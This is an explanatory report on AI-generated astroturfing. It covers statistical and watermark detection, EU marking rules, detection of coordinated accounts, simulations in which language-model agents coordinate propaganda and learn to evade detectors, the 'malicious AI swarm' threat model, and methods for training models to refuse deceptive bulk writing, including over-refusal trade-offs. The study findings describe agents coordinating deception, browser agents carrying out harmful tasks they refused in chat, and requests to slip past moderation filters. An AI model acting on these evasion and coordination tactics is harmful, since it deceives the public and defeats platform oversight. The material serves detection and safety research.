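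For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's comments and 45% of people's. A single comment is almost no evidence of who wrote it. But in 500 comments, the phrase would appear in about 275 if the model wrote them and about 225 if people did. Chance would usually shift either count by only about 11, so a detector that drew the line at 250 would be right nearly 99% of the time. Watermarks are also easier to detect across several comments. One marked comment of 20 tokens gives a z-score of 1.3, while ten of them, with 200 tokens in total, give 4.2.

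The jump in the fox8 results from single tweets to whole accounts is practical evidence for the reply, but the pooled texts must come from the same source. If only half of the tokens in a pool carry the watermark, the tester needs four times as much text to reach the same z. An operator who uses each account once leaves no collection to examine, unless the platform can group the accounts by other signals, such as timing and shared links. For their basic result, Chakraborty and colleagues also assumed that the texts were independent. Comments written from one prompt may repeat the same clues, so 500 of them can contain less evidence than 500 independent texts.

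Pooling scores from several posts doesn't correct a biased detector. If a detector consistently misclassifies one person's plain English as machine writing, averaging its scores for 20 of her posts will increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that older systems had until 2 December, so the duty now covers them too. Providers that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

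The Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but it doesn't prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives the details. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

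For most images and videos, the code requires both a watermark and signed information attached to the file. Plain text loses attached information when someone copies it into a comment box, so the code requires only a watermark for text. Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, although the code accepts that the watermark may be less reliable than in very long text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking affects quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. Many comments and almost all short reviews fall below the 200-token threshold.

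Article 50(4) separately requires people and organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, with different treatment for text that someone has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. Astroturfers have an obvious reason to ignore that rule. The duty on providers is more useful against deception because the mark doesn't depend on the poster's honesty.

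Anthropic has extended its watermark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, though some settings can make the mark unreliable on six of them. Anthropic also warns that heavily edited, paraphrased or translated text may no longer carry a detectable mark. Its detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers, news media and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The published examples don't include social media platforms, which would have the most posts to check. The code allows providers to restrict access to text detectors in this way because text watermarks are less reliable.

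IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that a platform with access to every detector would still have to run each provider's test separately. False positives would add up across the tests. If each of 20 tests wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, about 2% of human texts would be flagged by at least one. The platform could reduce these errors by setting stricter thresholds, but it would then need longer texts to detect the watermarks.

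## Can platforms detect the campaign instead of the text?

A text detector is more accurate when it has many texts from one source, but a platform first has to work out which accounts have the same operator. Coordination detection looks for groups of accounts whose shared timing, links or targets suggest a single operator. Someone who uses 500 false names to oppose a cycle lane can word every comment differently, but the comments still serve one purpose and often link to the same pages or reply to the same people.

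### From traces to clusters

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method. They assume that unconnected people act somewhat independently, and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination. An analyst who follows the method takes these steps:

1. List the traces that each account leaves, such as its links, hashtags, images, usernames, reposts and posting times. Leave out accounts with too few traces to judge.
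2. Give rare traces more weight. Many unconnected people mention the same celebrity, but few link to the same obscure page.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strongest ties, such as the top 0.5% or 1%.
5. Group the accounts that are still connected, and read what each group has posted.

Suppose 1,000 accounts on a city's discussion site post about the cycle lane, and an analyst compares four of them. One way to weight a trace is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that left the trace.

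| Trace | Accounts that left it | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the local paper's story | 500 | 1.10 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cycle lane hashtag | 250 | 1.61 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reply to a councillor's three-year-old post | 10 | 4.62 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Link to a bakery's page | 10 | 4.62 | | | ✓ | |
| Link to a little-known new website | 4 | 5.53 | ✓ | ✓ | | |

The analyst then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with the same pattern of traces. If a and b are the two accounts' lists of weights, with 0 for any trace an account didn't leave, the similarity is

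Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

The squared weights of the traces that A and B share add up to 54.4. The squared weights of all of A's traces add up to 55.6, and those of all of B's add up to 54.4, so the similarity is 54.4/√(55.6 × 54.4), or 0.99.

| Pair | Similarity if all traces count equally | Similarity with rare traces weighted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| C and D | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| A and D | 0.71 | 0.26 |
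| A and C | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| B and D | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| B and C | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Without the weights, C and D look almost as suspicious as A and B, although C and D share only a popular story and a popular hashtag. With the weights and a cut-off of 0.9, only the tie between A and B remains. The calculation doesn't use the comments' wording, so an operator can't change the result by having a language model reword them.

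### When real people coordinate

A and B may have a similarity of 0.99 because they are two false identities, or because they are two shopkeepers in a traders' association whose newsletter linked to the new website and suggested writing to the councillor.

Pacheco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real data. They searched for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 American midterm elections, and found 1,809. They chose hashtags partly because they expected operators to paraphrase messages with language models such as GPT-2 while keeping the same tags. On one day, the largest group was 404 accounts that had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which addressed a message to President Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence. One pair of accounts advertised an online casino, and another promoted candidates endorsed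 by an animal welfare group.

The researchers also checked coordinated accounts with a tool that scores how automated an account looks. In two of the three cases where they could do this, most of the accounts looked human. A platform that removed every account in a cluster would therefore punish activists who share a campaign's hashtags and fans who agree to promote a singer's new single at midnight. Before acting, the platform needs evidence that one person runs several of the accounts or that their owners are hiding a sponsor. Sign-up details and internet addresses can help show this, but outside researchers usually can't see them.

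### How well does it work on real operations?

A fixed similarity cut-off such as 0.9 is unfair to busy accounts, because people who post a lot about one subject share many traces by chance. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in data on a Cuban operation. If who used which hashtag depended only on chance, two accounts with ten hashtag uses each would typically have a similarity of about 0.2, while two with 500 uses each would typically be above 0.9.

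The software compares the similarity of each pair of accounts with what chance would produce for accounts that active. It assigns hashtags at random, in proportion to their popularity, and repeats this 100,000 times. Two pairs in the Cuban data both had a similarity of about 0.74. Random assignment matched that score less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair but more than 90% of the time for the busier one, so only the quieter pair was suspicious.

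Silva and colleagues combined the results for hashtags, links and retweets, and tested eight versions of the method on nine operations that Twitter had exposed. They compared the operations' accounts with ordinary ones that discussed similar topics. The best version had an average AUROC of about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 1.0 on one Venezuelan operation but 0.34 on one Iranian operation, where the ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the fake ones.

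These scores cover only accounts with enough traces to compare. About half of the 9,822 accounts in the nine operations met the minimum. In another Iranian operation, only 227 of 2,519 did. A platform using the method would miss accounts below the minimum, however well it ranked the others.

In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's tests on Telegram, matching links identified a campaign perfectly when its posts carried the same link but didn't help otherwise. Matching posting times also depended on the campaign's schedule. Combining several traces makes a detector less dependent on any one of the campaign's habits.

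They also simulated a campaign persuading people. In each of two runs, 15 of 120 ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's story, and a detector that compared the meaning of posts flagged 11 of those 15. It also flagged about half of the other ordinary channels, so repeating the story may not explain all 11 flags. Still, the simulation illustrates a real difficulty for detectors, because someone persuaded by a campaign may post much like one of its members.

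A single account's behaviour can reveal that it is fake. In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) studied 99 Reddit accounts that the company had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran false accounts around the 2016 American election. One set of classifiers used only what each account did and when, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment, while another used only the text. The best behavioural classifier had an F1 score of 0.949, averaged over fake and ordinary accounts, compared with 0.912 for the text.

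After just three actions, the gap was much wider (0.914 to 0.742). The fake accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas new users more often joined an existing discussion. But 18 of the 99 fake accounts behaved much more like ordinary users. All 99 also came from one organisation, so the classifiers may have learned that organisation's habits rather than those of fake accounts in general.

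Detectors trained on one country's information operations may work poorly on another's. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, trained detectors on posts and how they spread. The average F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 when the training and test accounts came from the same country's operations, but 0.52 to 0.55 when they came from different countries' operations. The data came from past operations, whose operators weren't trying to evade these detectors. Tian and Rizoiu then trained a detector against simulated accounts that kept adapting to it. Its F1 on unfamiliar operators was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for a detector trained only on the past data.

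### What researchers can no longer see

Twitter used to show which app had sent each tweet. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used this information to study 43 operations that the company took down between 2018 and 2021. They found that campaigns linked to a dozen countries used 48 apps whose names began with "erased" and ended in a number. They suspect that a supplier rented the apps to different operators, but can't confirm this because the apps are no longer accessible. Other operators gave their apps names that looked like Twitter's own. Using apps as a signal alongside hashtags, links and retweets improved detection modestly but consistently.

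Twitter, now called X, has since removed the app information, made its data extremely expensive for researchers, and stopped providing archives of the operations it took down. Researchers who kept copies of the archives can still use them. Silva and colleagues tested their 2026 method on nine operations from the period when Twitter still provided the archives. These campaigns predate ChatGPT, so the results don't show how well the method would find accounts run by today's models.

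X still has records it doesn't publish, so outsiders can't check its conclusion about a suspected campaign. If X reports few campaigns in a year, they also can't tell whether there were fewer campaigns or X searched less.

### When language models run the accounts

Because recent data is scarce, researchers have built simulations in which AI agents run the accounts. An agent uses a language model to decide what to do as well as what to write. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Southern California (USC) and two other universities, put 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of whom leaned towards the campaign's side. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model.

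The researchers tried three arrangements and ran each three times, for 50 rounds. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which another agent combined into a shared plan.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
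| Operators' reposts that came from other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in the meaning of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Average reposts of an operator's post by ordinary agents | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

If the operators had reposted other accounts at random, about 18% of their reposts would have been of fellow operators' posts. Even operators who didn't know their teammates reached 82%, probably because they could recognise posts that promoted the same candidate and hashtag. Telling operators who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as holding regular planning sessions. One agent said it was reposting a message because several teammates had already engaged with it.

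*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's own account, reports that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results. "Autonomously" needs some qualification, because people chose the operators and their goal, and in two of the three arrangements told them who was on their team. The research paper's main text says the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but its appendix says the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents did choose their own tactics, which would save someone running a campaign a lot of work.

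The most useful finding for a platform is that the operators' reposts were about three times as similar to one another as those of ordinary agents, and the similarity rose as the operators became better organised. But the researchers didn't ask the operators to avoid detection, or test whether a detector could find them among the millions of accounts on a real site.

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to create 45,745 accounts and 77,037 tweets about an invented song contest, and compared them with figures from an earlier study of about 200 million Twitter users.

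| Average per post | Generated accounts | Real bots | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The generated accounts were much more polite than real people, and a detector could use that difference. But the difference partly reflects how Ng and Carley prompted the model, because more detailed instructions brought the generated accounts' language closer to that of real accounts.

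The network of replies and reposts also looked artificial. It split into separate star-shaped groups like those around a real bot, while the network around a real person was more tangled. But the researchers' software, not the language model, chose whom to interact with, and it favoured accounts in the same community or with the same message. This makes the pattern weaker evidence about language models than it seems. When the researchers loosened that rule, the network looked more like a real one, although its measurements still differed.

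Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, tested 11 existing methods for detecting bot accounts. They built a collection called BotSim-24 from the activity of 1,907 real people in six Reddit news communities and 1,000 accounts run by GPT-4o mini, which wrote posts and chose what to reply to. The researchers gave these accounts believable profiles and levels of activity. They trained each method separately on BotSim-24 and on five older collections of Twitter accounts, then tested it on accounts it hadn't seen from the same collection. The table shows the accuracy of three methods on BotSim-24 and two of the older collections.

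| What the method examined | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and activity statistics (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Interactions between accounts as well as their features (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Humans made up 66% of the accounts in BotSim-24, so a program that labeled every account human would have been more accurate than the text method. The method that used interactions did better on BotSim-24 than on TwiBot-20, which seems to support looking at the campaign instead of the text.

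Part of that success came from a flaw in the data. The researchers had collected the human activity beforehand, so the bots could reply to people but no person replied to a bot. A detector could learn that any account with replies from people was human. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the links to imitate people answering bots, accuracy declined at first. The Zurich experiment on Reddit showed that people do answer such accounts, so the 89.9% is probably too high.

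### The argument about AI swarms

In January 2026, 22 researchers warned in the journal *Science* that networks of such agents could undermine democratic debate. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Their argument has five main premises:

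1. One operator can run thousands of AI personas.
2. The personas can coordinate and improve their tactics faster than a human team.
3. They can vary their appearance, language and timing enough to escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity.
4. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a crowd of false voices can change what they believe.
5. Platforms make money from engagement, and fake accounts add to it, so companies may not do enough on their own.

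If all five hold, an operator could stay inside a community for months or years and gradually shift its views without anyone noticing. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a conditional risk and distinguish what researchers have documented from what they expect.

**Scale and autonomy.** The USC simulation supports the claim that agents can coordinate, but only on a small scale. Real operators seem to be moving more slowly. In *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the contractor Two Six Technologies summarizes its own research on false X accounts that promoted Russian or Chinese interests between 2024 and 2026. Each country's network had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts and did not grow much over the period. The accounts halved their output, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. The company concludes that operators probably used AI to improve and translate posts rather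 than to produce more of them.

The same accounts now behave more like people. They post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. Two Six Technologies still reports average detection precision of 86% and recall of 83%. But its definition excludes accounts that discuss another country's politics without ever mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, and accounts made to spread a single story. An operator building trust in a community over several years might well use the first kind, so the figures don't show whether anyone could find a mature swarm.

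Operators can vary the wording and timing of posts more easily than they can hide what they promote. In 2026, only 10% of posts from the false accounts on X contained original material, and most spread other people's posts. The French agency's network that Anthropic exposed spread stories from its own websites, the accounts that OpenAI caught advertised the International Burke Institute's site, and Yang and Menczer's fox8 accounts followed one another. Platforms can compare the traces that these habits leave.

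Seeking an audience can also make an account easier to catch. When Tian and Rizoiu trained simulated accounts to attract more reactions, the accounts adopted the fast, emotional retweeting that had exposed earlier campaigns. But platforms can't always rely on this, because some of the simulated accounts first learned to attract reactions and later learned to avoid detection without losing that advantage.

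The real cases are a biased sample because they include only campaigns that somebody noticed. They show that many operators still leave shared links, targets and connections, but they can't rule out a swarm that doesn't. Swarms could plausibly evade detection, but there is little evidence that they already do so widely.

**Influence.** Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. But they argue that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes limits on how quickly and cheaply an operation can try new approaches. Cheaper experiments might help an operator find messages that spread, but they don't supply an audience. The typical account in Two Six Technologies' study got one like, share or other reaction for every three to 50 posts.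 About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year did better, with tens of thousands of followers each and an average of 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other fake accounts.

Luca Luceri, one of the USC researchers, told Ballon that aggressive detection could lower a platform's active user count, which might discourage companies from trying it. Fake accounts can also inflate the engagement that platforms sell to advertisers. But platforms do remove fake accounts in enormous numbers, and people may leave a site if they think they are talking to software. Schroeder and colleagues expect companies to keep manipulation at a tolerable level rather than eliminate it.

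Schroeder and colleagues want continuous monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and access for independent researchers that protects users' privacy. Platforms would also have to publish audited figures on bot traffic and stop paying for engagement from swarms. Advertising markets and app stores could exclude companies that didn't comply. They warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. They also favour stronger identity checks, such as proof of personhood, but note that verified accounts can be hijacked.

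Another proposal would let users see and hide posts that a detector rates as likely to come from a swarm. Users could report mistakes, but the swarm could abuse this by vouching for its own posts and reporting its opponents'. Genuine activists could also be labelled, since they too share links and post together. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a process for dealing with false positives.

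## What should a language model refuse to write in bulk, and how is it trained to?

Platforms have to infer who is behind a campaign from what its accounts do. The company that makes the language model can step in earlier, because the campaign's operator has to ask the model for the text. The company can use refusal training to teach the model to decline certain requests or to help with only a harmless part of them.

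It is hard to say which requests a language model should refuse. A shopkeeper's comment about a cycle lane, for example, is lawful and harmless by itself. The harm comes from posting 500 like it under invented names and hiding who ordered them. If the person running the campaign requests each comment in a new conversation, the model receives 500 ordinary requests, with no sign that they belong to a campaign.

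OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats spam and scams as difficult to prevent through refusals because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. OpenAI deals with them mainly outside the model. But some operators reveal their intent to deceive in the request itself. The team behind the Data Center Bandwagon campaign asked ChatGPT for comments that would appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. A model could decline that request without knowing how the comments would be used.

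### What developers forbid

Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and a company can suspend customers who break them. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Meta's 2024 policy for its open-weight model Llama 3.1.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
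| Persuasive writing | Allows help with a speech that a person will give, but bans lobbying and campaign messages at scale | Allows it if it doesn't deceive people | No general restriction |
| Impersonation | Banned | Bans impersonating real people, or inventing people, to mislead readers | Banned without consent or a legal right, as is passing off the model's output as human |
| Fake engagement | Bans spam and deceit, and lists fake testimonials, voter letters and comments | Bans astroturfing, fake reviews and misleading people about how widely others hold a view | Bans fake reviews and other fake engagement |
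| Hidden sponsors | Covered only by the general ban on deceit | Banned if the message is meant to influence the public or officials | No separate rule |

Anthropic's policy comes closest to describing astroturfing itself. The company has banned deceptive reviews and comments since at least its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company combined them after finding state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. The new section, in force since 12 November, covers commercial as well as political deception and forbids customers to build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns.

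OpenAI and Anthropic disagree more about honest campaigning. Suppose a candidate wants 2,000 personalised emails to voters, openly sent by her campaign. OpenAI forbids this even if a volunteer checks every email before it goes out. Anthropic used to ban campaign content too, but narrowed the ban in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the November version of Anthropic's policy also drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The candidate could apparently use Claude, as long as the emails didn't hide that an AI wrote them.

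Meta's rules are harder to enforce, because the company never sees the prompts of people who run Llama on their own computers.

### What developers want the model to do

A usage policy can ban something that the model will still write. For example, the Model Spec lets OpenAI's models write a persuasive speech for a candidate, because one speech for a general audience may be legitimate. It mainly restricts political persuasion that targets a specific group or person. The model shouldn't write posts that play on the economic anxieties of British 18- to 25-year-olds to turn them against the government, or a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities.

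That rule doesn't fit astroturfing very well, because five hundred comments from invented residents can address the whole city without targeting anyone. It may also prevent less persuasion than it seems to, since tailoring added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments.

It can also hinder honest users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments and decline to tailor them to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. These examples come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, but its *Model Release Notes* don't list political persuasion among the main changes of August 2026.

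Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sincere statements from performances that both sides understand. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay on request, even for a view it wouldn't endorse. By the same reasoning, Claude wouldn't be lying to a restaurant owner who ordered a fake review, since the owner knows it is fake. Training a model to be honest therefore isn't enough to make it refuse such a request.

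Claude is supposed to consider the harm to other people. Askell and colleagues list factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude causes it directly or helps someone else to. The number affected counts heavily against a large astroturfing campaign, even if each reader suffers little. But Askell and colleagues also say an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because it can deprive someone of useful work or information.

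Both documents describe goals that a trained model may not meet. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec's rules as a target for training and evaluation. The audit *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on OpenAI's rules overall.

### Clues in a request

A model usually can't see whether its text ends up in a comment section, but it can check the request for signs of false authorship or concealment. Most of these signs can also have innocent explanations.

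| Clue | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented first-person experience | "Say I ate there last night and loved the lamb" | The user did eat there |
| Many personas for one message | "Make the same point as a nurse, a student and a bus driver" | They are characters in a play |
| A hidden sponsor | "Don't mention that the developer is paying for this" | The text is an internal draft that will carry a disclosure later |
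| A wish to look human to moderators | "Add some typos so the filter won't flag it" | A detector has wrongly flagged the user's own writing |
| A place of posting | "Write one for each of our 12 accounts on the review site" | The accounts openly belong to 12 branches of a company |

The number of texts requested is a less reliable sign of deception than it seems. Advertisers routinely try dozens of versions of the same slogan, and even one fake review is deceptive.

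Clues are more useful in combination. Suppose one in 100 requests for a batch of comments comes from someone who plans to deceive readers, so the odds of deception are 1 to 99. If deceivers are 50 times as likely as honest users to ask for many personas, the odds for a request that does so are 50 to 99, or 34%. A model that refused all such requests would turn away about two honest people for every deceiver. If deceivers are also 20 times as likely to ask for help getting past a filter, the odds for a request with both clues are 1,000 to 99, or 91%. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the clues are independent, but the same logic applies to real requests.

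### Six pairs of requests

In each row below, the two requests have a similar subject or format. They differ in who appears to be speaking or in what the user plans to do with the text.

| Help with | Decline | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten versions of a restaurant's advert | Ten reviews by customers who don't exist | Invented experience |
| A letter template that names the campaign group behind it | 200 letters from invented constituents | Many personas and a hidden sponsor |
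| Correcting a shopkeeper's own comment | Rewriting her comment for 50 fake accounts | Many personas |
| An opinion piece for a company director to sign | The same piece under an invented professor's name | A false author and a hidden sponsor |
| Explaining why a forum's filter removed an honest post | Rewording an advert until the filter mistakes it for a member's post | An attempt to fool moderators |
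| Twelve villagers' comments for a scene in a novel | The same twelve comments for a real council consultation | The place of posting |

The ten adverts and ten reviews could praise the same lamb in nearly the same words. Readers know a restaurant pays for its adverts, so they can discount the praise. They give a review more weight because they think a customer wrote it, and a fake review exploits that trust. If the owner asks for fake reviews, the model could instead write an email inviting customers to leave honest ones.

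A letter template may bring the council as many letters as a fake campaign, but each comes from someone who chose to send it. Software that writes a different letter for each supporter could also be honest if the supporter supplied the reasons, read the result and knew who ran the tool. Philip Morris's "Your Voice Your Choice" tool did not meet this standard, because it sometimes added arguments that the user hadn't chosen and named the company only in small print. OpenAI's rules are stricter than the table on this point because they ban lobbying altogether.

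The novelist's request is harder to judge because an operator can also claim to be writing a novel. If the request is for a dozen comments, the model should probably believe the user, because the text would save a deceiver very little work and refusing would fail a real novelist. But if the user asks for 1,200 comments, each under 90 words and in a spreadsheet with a column for usernames, the number and format are evidence that the comments aren't for a novel.

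### Spam for training a filter

People who build spam filters also need fake messages. Trokhymovych and colleagues, for example, needed model-written imitations of real messages to train their detectors. Someone working on a review site might reasonably ask for 5,000 fake restaurant reviews in varied styles, but a spammer might want the same file.

Asking users about their purpose would achieve little, because a spammer can also say the text is for a filter. OpenAI's rules forbid its models from asking people to clarify their intentions as a way of deciding whether to refuse. If the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually assume good faith and help.

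A model can make the file less useful for spamming by inventing the restaurants, leaving out working links and labeling each row as synthetic. But a spammer could delete the labels and replace the names in seconds, and a filter trained only on reviews without links might miss spam that contains them. These precautions seem sufficient for a few dozen examples. If the request is for thousands of messages in the style of a named site's members, the developer is better placed than the model to check who the customer is.

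OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions to its policies. Anthropic mentions programmes that give verified users adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for research on spam. Its policy requires customers to get permission before training an AI model on Claude's output. Read literally, that covers a spam filter, so the review site might need Anthropic's approval even if Claude would write the reviews. OpenAI restricts such training only for models intended to replace its own, which a spam filter presumably isn't.

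### Training on example refusals

Developers have published several methods for training models to refuse requests. Their papers mostly cover dangers such as weapons and self-harm, so it is less certain how well the methods work for astroturfing, where the text itself often looks harmless.

The most direct method is to show the model good refusals. Ouyang and colleagues set out the general procedure in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), and Touvron and colleagues applied it to safety in *Llama 2* (2023):

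1. People write requests that might produce harmful answers, along with a safe answer to each.
2. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of those answers more probable.
3. People compare different answers that the model has written. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer.
4. The original model writes more answers and the reward model scores them. The developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely, a process called reinforcement learning.

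Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues made models substantially safer by adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data. When they added too many, the models began refusing harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal.

If every request for a restaurant review in the training data is refused, a model may learn to refuse anything that mentions reviews, including a diner's request to tidy the English in her own review. Pairing the refusals with helpful answers to requests like the diner's discourages this, because the word "review" no longer predicts a refusal and the model has to rely on something else, such as whether the customer exists. The refused and answered requests should be as similar as possible in length, tone and subject, or the model may learn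 to rely on one of those differences instead.

Refusals learned in conversation don't always carry over to agents. Kumar and colleagues found in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (2024) that models which refused harmful tasks in chat often carried them out in a web browser. An agent might receive a file of finished comments and an instruction to post the next one, with no request to write anything deceptive. Developers therefore need training examples of agents stopping partway through a task, such as when the next step is to log in as a fifth supposed resident. They also need examples of agents rightly continuing, such as when managing five branch accounts for one company.

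### Rewarding answers that follow written principles

Collecting human judgements is slow, and a developer that changes its rules may have to collect them again. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses a model to judge harmlessness according to written principles:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request.
2. The developer prompts it to criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from a list, and then to rewrite the answer. It can go through this several times.
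3. The developer trains a model on the rewritten answers.
4. That model writes two answers to each of many further requests, and another model judges which one better fits a principle.
5. A reward model learns from these judgements, and reinforcement learning follows as before.

A principle against astroturfing might be to prefer the answer less likely to mislead readers about how many people hold a view. On its own, this principle would reward a model for refusing everything, since a refusal never misleads anyone about public opinion. Researchers guarded against this by also training the reward model on human judgements of helpfulness, but models they trained for too long still became harsh or added stock reassurances.

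Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided OpenAI's rules into small statements that a model can check, such as whether an answer refuses or whether it lectures the user. If H is an answer's ordinary helpfulness score, its total reward is

R = H + Σwᵢφᵢ.

Here φᵢ is the grading model's estimated probability that statement i is true of the answer, and wᵢ is a weight. The rules can reward a refusal for one type of request and penalise it for another.

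Suppose a refusal adds 2 points when the policy forbids the request and loses 2 when the policy allows it. A lecture costs 1 point and an invented customer experience costs 4. These are the scores for one of the pairs above, with made-up values of H:

| Request | Answer | H | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten adverts | Writes them | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ten adverts | Refuses and lectures the user | 1 | −3 | −2 |
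| Ten fake reviews | Writes them | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Ten fake reviews | Refuses politely | 1 | +2 | 3 |

Training on both requests makes it costly for the model to settle on a single response to everything that resembles marketing.

When an agent does the work, the grader needs a record of the accounts the agent used and what it did with them, as well as the agent's closing message, which might only report that the task is complete. As of December 2025, Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* prohibited customers from using agents to manipulate online polls, fake likes or comments, run multiple accounts to get around a site's safeguards, or report users in bulk. A developer could turn these rules into statements for the grader.

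### Reasoning about a policy

A model trained by either of these methods can learn which answers score well without learning the rule behind them. Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught OpenAI's reasoning models the text of the policies:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
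3. The developer removes the policy from the request and trains the model on what remains. The model learns to recall the policy and apply it without a copy in front of it.
4. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers against the policy but doesn't see the reasoning. This avoids directly rewarding reasoning that merely looks good to the judge.

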